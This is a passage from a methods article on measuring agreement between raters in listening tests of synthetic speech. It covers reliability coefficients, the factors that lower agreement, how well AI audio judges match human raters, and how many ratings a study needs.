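| Similarity to the speaker | 0.146 | 0.591 | 0.54 |
| Intelligibility | 0.368 | 0.808 | 0.80 |

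The last column is only a rough check, because ordinal alpha isn't the single-rater ICC of the researchers' model, but the two methods give similar results. Averaging seven raters gives a fairly dependable naturalness score despite weak agreement between individual raters, but a much less dependable similarity score.

Researchers can also solve the Spearman–Brown formula for the number of raters, using a pilot study with a few raters to estimate how many the main study needs. But the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If one person controls two of the five accounts that rated a clip, the clip has only four people's opinions. The duplicate also makes the ratings look more alike, so the rater count and the measured agreement are both too high.

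### Comparing each rater with everyone else

Another approach is to ask how well each rater's ordering matches that of the rest of the crowd. Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity*, used a leave-one-out rank correlation. For each rater, they took the conditions (types of speech degradation) that the rater had scored and calculated the rater's average score for each. They then calculated the averages of all the other raters for the same conditions, and took the Spearman correlation between the two lists. The final figure is the mean over all raters:

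reliability = (1 / number of raters) × Σ Spearman(rater u's averages, everyone else's averages)

Each rater is left out of the group scores they are compared with because including their own scores would inflate the correlation, especially when there are few raters.

Suppose the same three people rated every clip in the earlier example, with one giving all the first ratings, another all the second and the last all the third. The first person's scores put the clips in the order 1, 4, 2, 3 from best to worst. The averages of the other two people's scores give the same order, so the first person's correlation is 1. The other two people each give the same score to two clips whose average scores from the rest of the group differ, so their correlations are 0.95. The average of the three correlations is 0.97.

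Naderi and colleagues applied the method to three crowdsourced tests of degraded speech, each on a different platform. The last column compares the crowd's averages with a laboratory's.

| Test | Platform | Raters | Leave-one-out correlation | Spearman correlation with laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British English | Mechanical Turk | 68 | 0.79 | 0.971 |
| American English | Microworkers | 144 | 0.78 | 0.931 |
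| German | Clickworker | 64 | 0.75 | 0.891 |

The tests in which raters agreed more also produced results closer to the laboratory's, but three tests with different recordings are too few to show that one predicts the other.

These figures are not comparable with ICCs because the leave-one-out method compares one person with the average of many, which contains little noise. In theory, a single rater's scores correlate with the clips' true quality at the square root of the single-rater ICC, so a correlation of 0.79 corresponds to an ICC of about 0.63. This conversion is rough because the method uses ranks and because Naderi and colleagues applied it to conditions, each covering several recordings. Harshness also doesn't affect the correlation, so a rater who scores everything two points too low can still get a correlation of 1.

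The method is good for finding individual raters who disagree with the crowd. But a rater who gives every clip a 4 doesn't rank the clips, so their correlation can't be calculated. If the software silently skips these raters, the average leaves out some of those most likely to have been careless. Researchers can instead set their correlation to zero or report how many were skipped.

### Paired preferences

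A rater who hears two voices and picks one has given a category, not a score, so the nominal coefficients apply. Fleiss' kappa works if every pair of clips has the same number of raters, and nominal alpha works even if the number varies. Interfaces usually randomise which clip plays first, so the experimenter has to convert answers like "the first one" into system names before computing agreement. Otherwise two raters who both preferred system A can appear to disagree.

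This translation affects kappa. Suppose two raters compare voices A and B on 100 sentences. Both choose A for 85 sentences and B for 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater choosing A for 5 of them. These are the same counts as for the 100 replies, so kappa is again 0.44. Now suppose the experimenter tosses a coin for each sentence to decide which voice to label X and which Y. The raters still agree on 90 sentences, but each now chooses X about half the time, so chance agreement falls to about 0.50 and kappa computed from these labels rises to about 0.80.

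The 0.80 better measures whether listeners share a preference, because it compares their agreement with what would be expected if they chose by coin toss. The 0.44 measures how well they agree about which sentences are exceptions to A's general superiority. Experimenters should choose the labelling that fits their question and report which one they used.

If one rater votes for A and another reports a tie, nominal alpha counts this as a full disagreement, the same as if the second rater had voted for B. With interval alpha, and a win for A coded as −1, a tie as 0 and a win for B as +1, a disagreement between A and B counts four times as much as one between A and a tie. The same approach works for answers from −3 to +3, provided that a positive number always favours the same system.

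Many preference tests collect only one judgement per pair of clips, to cover more pairs. No agreement coefficient is possible then, because no two raters have answered the same question. The usual alternative is a statistical model of preference, such as the Elo ratings that Du and colleagues used, or one by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Thurstone's model treats a listener's impression of each clip as a normally distributed quantity. If clip i has a mean impression of μ_i with standard deviation σ_i, and clip j likewise, then:

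P(i preferred to j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference measured in standard deviations into a probability. Lin and colleagues train their automatic judge with a version of this formula, which turns the judge's scores into preferences that they can compare with people's.

The model also gives the level of agreement to expect from honest raters. Suppose two clips have mean impressions of 4.0 and 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. An attentive rater will prefer the better clip 69% of the time, so two independent raters will give the same answer with probability 0.69² + 0.31², or 57%, compared with 50% if they answered at random.

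### Matching the coefficient to the format

The format of the answers and the assignment of raters to clips together narrow the choice.

| Format | Same raters hear every clip | Different raters for each clip |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, categories | Cohen's kappa or AC1 for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for more | Nominal alpha, or Fleiss' kappa if every clip has equally many ratings; AC1 beside them if one answer is rare |
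| Five-point opinion scale | Two-way ICC, or weighted kappa for two raters | One-way ICC, or ordinal or interval alpha |
| MUSHRA sliders, 0 to 100 | Two-way ICC | One-way ICC or interval alpha |
| Choice between two clips | Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa | Nominal alpha, or a preference model if each pair has one rating |
| Comparison from −3 to +3 | Two-way ICC | Interval alpha |

MUSHRA with crowdsourced raters fits neither column exactly, because different people score different recordings but each person scores every version of a recording on the same page. If the goal is only to find the better codec, a rater who places all the sliders low does little harm, and a crossed random-effects model can separate that habit from real disagreement. If the scores themselves matter, as when a company tracks one codec over several years, the rater's habit is part of the error and the one-way form is right.

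## Reading agreement figures when the items are audio

If a test of synthetic voices produces an alpha of 0.45, the raters may have been careless, or they may have rated carefully but heard ten nearly identical voices, used different listening equipment or had different tastes. Comparing the alpha with a published threshold does not show which explanation is correct.

### Where 0.80 and 0.67 come from

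Many researchers call ratings reliable if Krippendorff's alpha is at least 0.80, and good enough for tentative conclusions if it is at least 0.667. Koudounas and colleagues apply these thresholds to translated speech and credit them to content analysis, in which people follow written instructions to sort texts such as articles and interviews into categories. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide for researchers who do this sorting, describes 0.667 as a common rule of thumb for the lowest alpha that supports any conclusion.

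The limits make sense for that work. People who follow the same instructions should reach the same answer, and after a trial on a shared sample, each text often goes to only one of them. The results therefore depend on how far one person can replace another, which alpha measures.

In a listening test, raters give their opinions and the experimenter averages several of them. The naturalness ratings in the Persian speech test had an alpha of 0.418, which would fail both limits, even though their averages were fairly reliable. Holding single-rater alpha to 0.80 is the wrong test for researchers who publish averages.

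*krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a software package for computing alpha, uses a different scale. It calls 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", and suggests that the right threshold may depend on the context. An alpha of 0.476 is therefore moderate on this scale but too low for any conclusion on the other.

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.476 for 6,902 recordings of acted emotional speech. Five listeners named the emotion in each recording, giving 34,510 judgements. Single judgements matched the emotion the speaker was trying to express 66% of the time, and the listeners' most common answer matched it 79% of the time. Keeping only the 33,200 judgements marked as good quality raised alpha to 0.501. If poor-quality judgements had caused most of the disagreement, the rise should have been much larger.

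Averages can be useful even when agreement is lower still. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), untrained listeners in three countries rated the tastes that pieces of music suggested to them. Alpha was 0.19 in Argentina, 0.17 in Japan and 0.10 in Italy. On a scale from 0 to 1, two listeners' ratings of the same piece differed by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, only slightly less than the 0.33 expected if they had picked points at random. But the Italian group, which had the lowest agreement, had the clearest pattern in its averages. The researchers treat their results as tendencies of whole groups, which is all that such ratings can support.

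### The spread of quality

The single-rater ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between clips, so it depends on the clips as well as the raters. Suppose a rater's noise has a variance of 1, meaning that scores typically miss a clip's true quality by about a point. If the clips' true quality also has a variance of 1, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the experimenter then tests only good voices and the variance between clips falls to 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, even though the same raters are just as accurate as before.

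| Variance between clips | Noise variance | Single-rater ICC | Reliability of the mean of eight raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The first row shows how demanding the 0.80 limit is. A variance of 4 is the largest possible on a five-point scale, and it occurs only when half the clips deserve a 1 and the other half a 5. No realistic set of voices would reach 0.80 with this much noise.

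In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three annotators scored 209 recordings of a customer-support voice agent on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. Most scores were near the top of the scale, and the average for how well the agent handled accents was 4.88. Ordinal alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.08.

The researchers had deliberately damaged 57 of the recordings, for example by adding noise or cutting speech off. On audio clarity, the average Spearman correlation between two annotators was 0.47 across all 209 recordings and 0.07 across the 152 undamaged ones. The annotators could hear the damage, but they barely agreed on which ordinary conversations sounded clearer. Adding bad clips to a test raises its agreement figure, so a study that does this should also report agreement without them.

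Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the shape of the score distribution and argue that the annotators agreed on most sessions in absolute terms. Their evidence is that 90.9% of an AI model's speech-clarity scores were within one point of the annotators' average, which doesn't show that the annotators were close to each other. One annotator averaged 3.74 on speech clarity and another 4.85, so their scores must have differed by at least 1.11 points on average, even though all three annotators had attended a meeting to align their standards.

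Differences in harshness like this can push alpha below zero. Suppose three raters score every clip 4, 5 and 5. Two of the three pairs of raters differ by a point on every clip, so observed disagreement is 0.67. A third of all ratings are 4s and the rest are 5s, so two ratings picked at random differ 44% of the time, which makes expected disagreement 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.67 / 0.44, or −0.5. This can happen when all three raters listen carefully and the clips are equal in quality.

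Reporting the typical spread of ratings within a clip helps, because that number doesn't depend on the range of quality in the test. In the table above, the standard deviation within a clip is one point in every row.

### The other clips in the test

Raters' scores for a clip depend on what else they hear, which the calculation above doesn't account for. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) tested listeners' tendency to use the whole scale even when every clip is good.

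An earlier test covered 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems from over a decade of research and some natural voices. Four new tests then used the best-scoring half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth of these sources, with new listeners each time. The smallest test had 11 sources, five of them natural speech. The table shows the results for those 11 in all the tests.

| Sources in the test | Listeners | Significant differences among the top 11 (of 55 pairs) | Spearman correlation with the top 11's original scores |
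|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 2 | |
| 93 | 64 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 25 | 0.31 |

In the original test, nobody gave any of the top 11 systems a score of 1, but many listeners did when they heard only those 11. The lowest-ranked system scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally. Listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality, since they still chose high scores more often than low ones.

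The correlations fell partly because the original test had barely separated the top 11, so much of their original order was probably due to chance. The two pairs that had differed significantly kept their order in the new tests.

Stretching the scale partly makes up for a narrow range of quality. If listeners double the gaps between good voices and their noise stays the same, the variance between clips rises from 0.25 to 1 and the ICC returns from 0.2 to 0.5. If the noise comes from uncertain hearing, though, it will probably double too, and the ICC will stay at 0.2. The extra significant differences that Cooper and Yamagishi found suggest that some of the gain is real.

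The same effect can lower agreement within one study. Suppose half the raters hear a decent voice among broken ones and give it a 4, and the other half hear it among excellent ones and give it a 3. The two halves disagree by a point even though every rater was careful. Giving each rater a similar mix of good and bad clips prevents this.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Cooper and Yamagishi note that published averages for Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser, went from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The figures are weak evidence because the listeners, sentences and versions of the system all differed, but being rated alongside better systems would produce the same decline.

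### Equipment, familiarity and taste

Differences in playback equipment can make raters disagree even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose half the clips in a test have a faint hiss. Raters with headphones give those clips a 3 and the clean clips a 5. Raters with laptop speakers can't hear the hiss and give every clip a 5. If half the raters are in each group, interval alpha is 0.33, but if everyone wore headphones it would be 1.

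Experience with AI also changes what people notice. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people played an online game in which they listened to short dialogues and decided whether one speaker was a person or a machine. Those who reported the most familiarity with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and those who reported the least were right 64.2% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two players from the most familiar group would agree on about 67% of dialogues, and two from the least familiar group on about 54%. Players earned points for correct answers, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Younger groups also did better, but gender and education made little difference.

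Familiarity with an accent may have a similar effect. A rater who grew up hearing Indian English might notice that a synthetic voice stresses the wrong syllable, while a rater who rarely hears the accent might assume the stress is part of it. The two would disagree, and adding more raters like the second would raise agreement while making the scores less accurate.

In other cases, raters hear the same thing but differ in how much they like it. One person may find a lively voice friendly while another finds it tiring. Demographic groups can also differ. In the Persian test, women rated how well the synthetic voice matched the original speaker at 3.82 on average, and men rated it at 4.30. With 11 raters in each group, the gap could be due to chance. Even if it is real, a gap of 0.48 between two equal groups adds only about 0.06 to the variance of the ratings, so it would explain little of the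 disagreement on that question.

### Some questions get more agreement than others

In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked three professional linguists to mark synthetic clips as either perfect or containing an error on each of ten qualities. Before the main work, everyone rated 50 practice clips and the team rewrote unclear instructions.

| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha |
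|---|---|
| Stress on the right syllable of a word | 0.82 |
| Correct sounds in each word | 0.77 |
| Pauses and phrase breaks in sensible places | 0.73 |
| Same speaker throughout | 0.71 |
| A voice that a human could physically produce | 0.71 |
| Suitable speed | 0.71 |
| Emphasis on the right words in the sentence | 0.66 |
| Emotion that fits the content | 0.60 |
| Suitable intonation | 0.47 |
| Suitable expressiveness | 0.46 |

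The linguists agreed most on qualities they could check in a dictionary and least on those where they had to decide how much variation in pitch or energy was enough. Rare errors can't explain the low figures, because the researchers balanced the clips so that half had an error on each quality. They also favored clips with unanimous ratings when they trimmed the data, which probably raised all ten figures somewhat. Trained linguists reached only 0.46 on expressiveness, so an experimenter shouldn't expect 0.80 from a crowd.

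Koudounas and colleagues found a similar split in translated speech. Alpha ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 on podcasts, from 0.76 to 0.89 on medical conversations, and from 0.68 to 0.85 on dubbed scenes. On dubbed scenes, alpha was lowest for lip synchronisation (0.68), then timing (0.72).

The lower agreement on dubbing than on podcasts seems more likely to come from the questions than from a narrow range of quality. An English sentence will rarely fit the mouth of someone speaking Japanese, so each rater had to decide how much mismatch to forgive. The average overall score for dubbing ran from 1.42 for the worst system to 4.97 for the official dub, while the podcast averages ran only from 2.59 to 4.81. That wider range should have given dubbing the higher agreement. With three people per clip, one unusually strict rater could also move the agreement figures a good deal.

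In the Persian test, ratings of speaker similarity were less reliable than ratings of naturalness. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues had raters listen to a recording of a real person, then a synthetic clip imitating that person's voice, and score the likeness from 1 to 5. The reliability of the mean opinion score for speaker similarity (SMOS) was 0.591, compared with 0.819 for naturalness, so about 41% of the variance in the similarity averages was noise.

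Reliability may be low partly because all 90 synthetic clips came from one system, which probably copied most voices about equally well. Comparing voices across two recordings is also hard. The low reliability undermines any claim that the system imitated one speaker better than another. It matters much less for the system's overall similarity score of 4.03, which averages about 600 ratings, although only 22 people gave them.

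### Disagreement as information or as noise

An experimenter might want to keep listeners' disagreement in the data because, in the emotion recordings, the more listeners chose the same emotion, the more often that was the emotion the speaker meant to express.

| Listeners who chose the most common answer | Recordings | Answer matched the intended emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 1,792 | 100% |
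| Four of five | 1,909 | 87% |
| Three of five | 2,070 | 66% |
| Two of five, with no tie | 416 | 48% |
| Tied | 715 | 60% |

A perfect match on all 1,792 unanimous recordings is suspicious, and the collection may have left out recordings that failed to convey their emotion, but the trend is still clear. A developer who trains a system on the majority answer alone will treat a recording that split listeners three to two the same as a unanimous one.

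Disagreement about taste can affect which voice a company should choose. Suppose every rater gives voice A a 3, while half the raters give voice B a 5 and the other half a 1. Both voices average 3.0. A company that must use one voice for every caller might choose A, but a company that lets customers pick from a menu should include B. Collecting more ratings won't make B's raters agree, and discarding either half would leave a score that is wrong for that half.

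The case for treating disagreement as rater error is strongest when the question has a correct answer. If a system stresses the wrong syllable of "harvest" and one linguist in three misses it, the dissenting vote adds no useful information about the clip. Bamgbose and colleagues found evidence that this kind of rater error hides real relationships. They compared the linguists' majority verdicts on expressiveness with scores from automatic predictors of speech quality. When they kept only clips on which all three linguists agreed, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.67 for one predictor and from 0.35 to 0.64 for another. They warn that the unanimous clips may have had more obvious errors, which would also raise the correlations.

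Averaging reduces noise, which explains a result that Koudounas and colleagues call a paradox. Raters agreed less about the timing of dubbed speech than about nearly everything else, but for dubbing into Japanese their average scores ranked the systems in exactly the same order as automatic timing measures did. An alpha of 0.72 for one rater means a reliability of about 0.89 for the average of three, and averaging over 25 scenes reduces the noise further. There were also only five versions to rank, so a perfect match is less impressive than it sounds.

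An experimenter can find out which kind of disagreement a study has by asking the same raters to score some clips again a week later. Suppose scores from two different raters correlate at 0.4, but a rater's first and second scores correlate at 0.8. If the variance of a rating is 1, then 0.4 of it is quality that everyone hears, 0.2 is random error, and the other 0.4 is specific to the rater and stable over time. Careless ratings would be less consistent, but this test can't separate the effects of taste, harshness, hearing and equipment. If a rater's two scores also correlated at 0.4, nearly all the disagreement would be random and averaging would be the right response.

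### Agreement as a yardstick for automatic judges

Companies increasingly use AI models instead of people to score speech. A natural test of such a model is whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, used raters recruited on Prolific to check an AI judge. Eleven raters marked whether the assistants' replies met written criteria. They agreed with each other on 79% of decisions (kappa 0.56) and with the judge on 83% (kappa 0.63).

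A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other without being better than a person. When two people disagree, either may be wrong, but a perfect judge would disagree with a person only when the person was wrong. If raters' mistakes are independent, 79% agreement means that each rater is right about 88% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them 88% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.75. That is the realistic ceiling, rather than the 0.56 between two people, and this judge was below it.

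Under the same assumptions, the judge was right about 93% of the time, more often than a typical rater. But the raters saw the judge's textual evidence before deciding, and if it influenced them, the agreement figure is too high. The judge also worked from transcripts, so the result supports using it to decide whether a reply followed instructions, but not how the reply sounded.

Du and colleagues tested that harder case with three models, including GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models scored non-verbal cues such as background sounds from raw audio, the correlation with people's scores dropped to near zero. When they instead read transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]", and so didn't have to detect the sounds themselves, the correlation was often above 0.85.

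Newer models have similar trouble. Bamgbose and colleagues asked four audio models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, to judge their clips. The linguists had an alpha of 0.71 on whether a voice was humanly possible, a quality the researchers had degraded by inserting glitches. No model's correlation with the linguists' verdicts exceeded 0.24 under any of the prompts tested, while several older quality predictors reached 0.4 to 0.6. The linguists' agreement rules out the explanation that the models failed because the question had no clear answer.

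Agreement between annotators is a poor benchmark for an automated rater when the annotators barely agree. Sayyad and colleagues report that on five of the eight qualities, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores correlated with their annotators' scores about as well as the annotators' scores correlated with one another, but the correlations between annotators on those five were between 0.01 and 0.17. On speech clarity, where the annotators' correlation was 0.01, random scores would have done about as well.

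Their other measure, the share of scores within one point of the human average, has a similar problem near the top of the scale. The model scored 92.3% on accent handling, but a program that gave every session a 5 would have scored at least 90%. With three raters, a session average more than one point below 5 must be at least 1.33 below it. Since the overall human average was 4.88, at most about 9% of sessions can have been that low.

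The damaged recordings were a better test. When the researchers overloaded the sound until it distorted, the annotators lowered their clarity scores on all eight clips, but the model did not lower its clarity score on any of them. It lowered its naturalness and overall fidelity scores on four clips, which the annotators did not do. The damage affected the model's scores in the wrong categories, and an overall correlation would not have revealed this.

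Besides checking how a judge ranks sessions, experimenters need to check whether it scores higher or lower than people do. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the sessions about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored several qualities much lower than people did. A company that switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro would see its voice agent appear to get worse even if the agent had not changed.

### When high agreement is a warning

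Raters can agree because they share a bias. In the study by Du and colleagues, people chose the longer of two replies 56.5% of the time, and the three AI judges did so between 52.0% and 58.6% of the time. Some longer replies may have been better, but to the extent that people and models favored length itself, their agreement came from a shared bias.

A preference for longer replies of this size adds little to agreement. If a person favours the longer reply 56.5% of the time and a model 58.6% of the time, and they otherwise choose at random, they will agree on 51% of pairs. If both favoured it 80% of the time, they would agree on 68%, which would look like modest agreement about quality.

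Instructions can also produce agreement. If raters learn to give a 5 to any clip without clicks, they will agree almost perfectly, but their scores will measure clicks rather than naturalness. The podcast ratings collected by Koudounas and colleagues should be checked for this problem. For translations into English, alpha for overall quality was 1.00 in all four language pairs. For each pair, three people rated six clips in five versions, giving 90 ratings. A single one-point disagreement would have lowered interval alpha to about 0.99, so the raters must have given practically identical scores.

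Such high agreement is very unusual for opinions on a five-point scale. The raters had detailed guidelines with examples of low, medium and high quality, which may explain some of the agreement. An experimenter who gets such a result should check that raters could not see each other's answers, then ask a few new listeners to score the same clips without the examples.

A strict filter has the same effect, particularly if it removes people for disagreeing with the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 careful raters always prefer voice A and 40 always prefer voice B. Two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time. If the experimenter discards everyone who disagrees with the majority, the remaining raters always agree, and the results no longer show that 40% of careful raters preferred voice B.

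Comparing agreement before and after filtering can expose this. In the emotion study, dropping 4% of the judgements raised alpha by 0.025, which is about the gain expected from removing a few poor ratings. If alpha jumps from 0.45 to 0.80 after a filter removes a third of the raters, the experimenter should check whether the removed raters agree with one another more than chance would predict.

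## How many ratings to collect, and how to analyse and report them

An experimenter can use the agreement between raters in a small pilot to plan the size of the main study. The size needed depends mostly on whether the study will compare single clips or whole AI systems.

### Raters per clip

Rearranged, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters, k, needed for a target reliability R when one rater has reliability ρ:

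k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

For the quality ratings in the *Cottage* study, ρ was 0.317. Raising the reliability of the average rating to 0.9 would take 0.9 × 0.683 / (0.317 × 0.1) = 19.4 raters, which rounds up to 20, four times as many as the study used.

The next table shows the same calculation for two questions from the Persian speech test by Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues, using ordinal alpha as a rough substitute for ρ.

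| Ratings | One rater | Raters for 0.7 | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian, similarity to the speaker | 0.146 | 14 | 24 | 53 |
| *Cottage*, quality | 0.317 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Persian, naturalness | 0.418 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

Raising the target reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 always multiplies the number of ratings needed by 2.25. Few studies need 0.9 for single clips, but it matters for training a program to predict clip scores or finding the individual clips that need repair. The pilot should use clips like those in the main study, because ρ falls when the clips are closer in quality.

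### Why comparing systems takes fewer raters per clip

Suppose a system has 100 clips with three ratings each, and a single rating is typically off by one point from the clip's true quality. The average of a clip's three ratings is then typically off by about 0.58 points. The average of all 300 ratings is off by only about 0.06 points from the clips' average true quality, because errors on different clips tend to cancel.

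Lo, Fu and colleagues (2019) made an early measurement of this in *MOSNet*, a paper on a program that predicts listeners' scores. They used ratings from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, a contest for software that makes one person's speech sound like another's. Each clip had four ratings, drawn from a pool of 267 listeners. Lo and colleagues picked 134 of the listeners at random, compared the average scores from that half with the averages from everyone, and repeated this 1,000 times.

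| Comparison of half the listeners with all | Clips | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.805 | 0.994 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.806 | 0.978 |
| Mean squared error | 0.396 | 0.005 |

The correlation for clips overstates how well half of the ratings match the full set, because the half is part of that set. The two would correlate at about 0.7 even if everyone had clicked at random. Maniati and colleagues resampled ratings of newer voices in the same way and got nearly the same Pearson correlations.

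Large comparisons of systems can therefore collect only a few ratings per clip. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* used three raters per clip for about 130,000 clip evaluations. If one rater's reliability were 0.317, the average of three would have a reliability of only 0.58, which is too low to judge a single clip with much confidence, though the system averages could still be very stable.

The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. Varadhan and colleagues took random subsets of the raters and sentences in their Hindi MUSHRA test and compared the resulting system scores with those from the full data. The average rank correlation was above 0.9 only with at least 20 raters, and it was always above 0.95 with more than 30 raters and 30 sentences. In small tests, adding raters helped more than adding sentences.

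When there are few systems, their ranking can change often even if the average rank correlation is 0.95. If the ranking covered five items (the three synthetic voices, the human recording and the anchor), swapping two neighbours would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so an average of 0.95 would mean such a swap in about half of the subsets.

### Sixty ratings or 150

Naderi and colleagues directly studied the effect of the number of ratings, using their three crowdsourced tests of degraded speech. For each condition, or type of degradation, they simulated smaller tests of 10 to 200 votes. They picked each vote by first choosing a rater, favouring those who had rated the condition more often, and then choosing one of that rater's votes for it. They ran 250 simulations at each size and compared the averages with laboratory scores.

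They fitted a curve to each test, which gives these Spearman correlations with the laboratory.

| Votes per condition | British English, Mechanical Turk | German, Clickworker | American English, Microworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.938 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| 30 | 0.963 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| 60 | 0.969 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.885 | 0.928 |
| 200 | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.930 |

The curves flatten between 60 and 100 votes, and going from 60 to 200 adds less than 0.01. Naderi and colleagues recommend at least 60 votes per condition.

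More votes improve the crowd's agreement with the laboratory only up to a limit, which depends on how the two groups differ. The limit was lowest in the German test. Its recordings had Swiss pronunciation and the laboratory had tested them in Switzerland, but 90.6% of the crowd came from Germany. On Mechanical Turk the crowd ranked the conditions well but differed from the laboratory by about 0.48 points on the five-point scale, however many votes the researchers drew. A linear correction reduced that gap to 0.17, so most of it was a consistent difference in how the two groups used the scale.

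Sixty votes are enough to rank conditions that differ a lot, but too few to separate two good voices. In this study, the 95% confidence intervals were narrower than 0.4 points above 60 votes, and getting them below 0.3 points took 115 votes.

*Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) makes an older, higher recommendation for synthetic speech. It surveyed the listening tests presented at Interspeech 2014, a large speech conference, and found that around 40% had ten listeners or fewer. It also reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a contest between synthetic voices, by drawing progressively larger groups of listeners and counting how many of the 55 pairs of systems differed significantly.

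Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 judgements for each average score, and significantly more for crowdsourcing. In their data, the naturalness ranking from 30 paid listeners in soundproof booths correlated above 0.98 with the final ranking. Online volunteers separated fewer pairs of systems than the same number of paid listeners, which supports the advice to collect more ratings when crowdsourcing.

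The two recommendations use different criteria. Naderi and colleagues looked for the number of ratings at which scores stop getting closer to the laboratory's, and Wester and colleagues looked for the number at which significant differences become stable. An experimenter who knows the smallest difference that matters can calculate the number of ratings instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d between two systems at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about 15.7 × s² / d² independent ratings, where s is the standard deviation of a rating. The confidence intervals in the 60-vote study imply that s was about 0.8.

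| True gap between two systems | Ratings per system |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 251 |
| 0.1 | 1,004 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many ratings. If a company expects its new voice to score 0.1 points higher than the old one, switching to paired comparisons will usually work better than buying a thousand five-point ratings of each voice.

Less noisy ratings also reduce the number needed. Varadhan and colleagues gave 20 raters per language a scoresheet for counting mispronunciations, odd pauses and other faults, and used a formula to turn each sheet into a MUSHRA score. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil, while the gap between the best and worst synthetic voice changed much less. By the sample-size formula above, the Hindi test would then need about half as many ratings and the Tamil test less than a quarter. The saving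 in money is smaller because each rating takes longer. The weights in the scoring formula also involve judgement, so the scores partly reflect what its designers thought mattered.

### Ordering enough to survive filtering

These numbers count only valid ratings. To end up with 60, an experimenter must order 60 divided by the share that will pass quality control, and that share varies widely. The lowest share among the studies here comes from *Audio-based Crowd-sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), in which Mechanical Turk raters listened to machine translations read aloud by a synthetic voice and compared each one with a written reference translation.

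About 20 of every 100 items were tests. Some repeated an earlier item, and others were copies in which the researchers had swapped words at random. A rater passed if a statistical test showed that their scores dropped more for the damaged copies than they changed for the repeats. Only 48 of 242 raters passed.

| Test | Share of ratings kept | Ratings to order for 60 valid ones |
|---|---|---|
| German speech, Clickworker | 97% | 62 |
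| British English speech, Mechanical Turk | 90% | 67 |
| American English speech, Microworkers | 68% | 89 |
| Spoken translations, Mechanical Turk | 20% | 296 |

People also drop out between screening and rating. In the British English test, 187 of 227 people passed the screening. The researchers invited 100 of them, 71 came back to rate, and 68 remained after the checks.

Ordering enough ratings to meet the target on average still leaves some clips short. Suppose the target is eight ratings per clip, 80% of submissions pass, and the experimenter orders ten. Clips will keep eight ratings on average, but about 32% will have seven or fewer. Reopening those clips afterwards is cheaper than ordering twelve or thirteen ratings for every clip.

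The experimenter should fix the target number of valid ratings in advance and collect more only until that number is reached. Someone who checks the scores after every batch and stops as soon as the new system is significantly ahead will eventually find a significant difference by chance, even if the two systems are equally good.

### Why ratings by one person count for less

The calculation for detecting a gap assumes that every rating is independent, but a harsh rater is harsh on most clips. Ten ratings from one person therefore contain less information about a voice than ten ratings from ten people.

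Suppose 15 raters each score ten clips of one voice, and the standard deviation of a rating is 0.8. If the experimenter treats the 150 ratings as independent, the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 0.13. Now suppose that a fifth of the variance comes from stable differences between raters. The variance of the average is then larger by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of ratings per rater and r is the share of variance due to differences between raters. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 150 ratings are equivalent to about 54 independent ones, and the correct interval is plus or minus 0.21.

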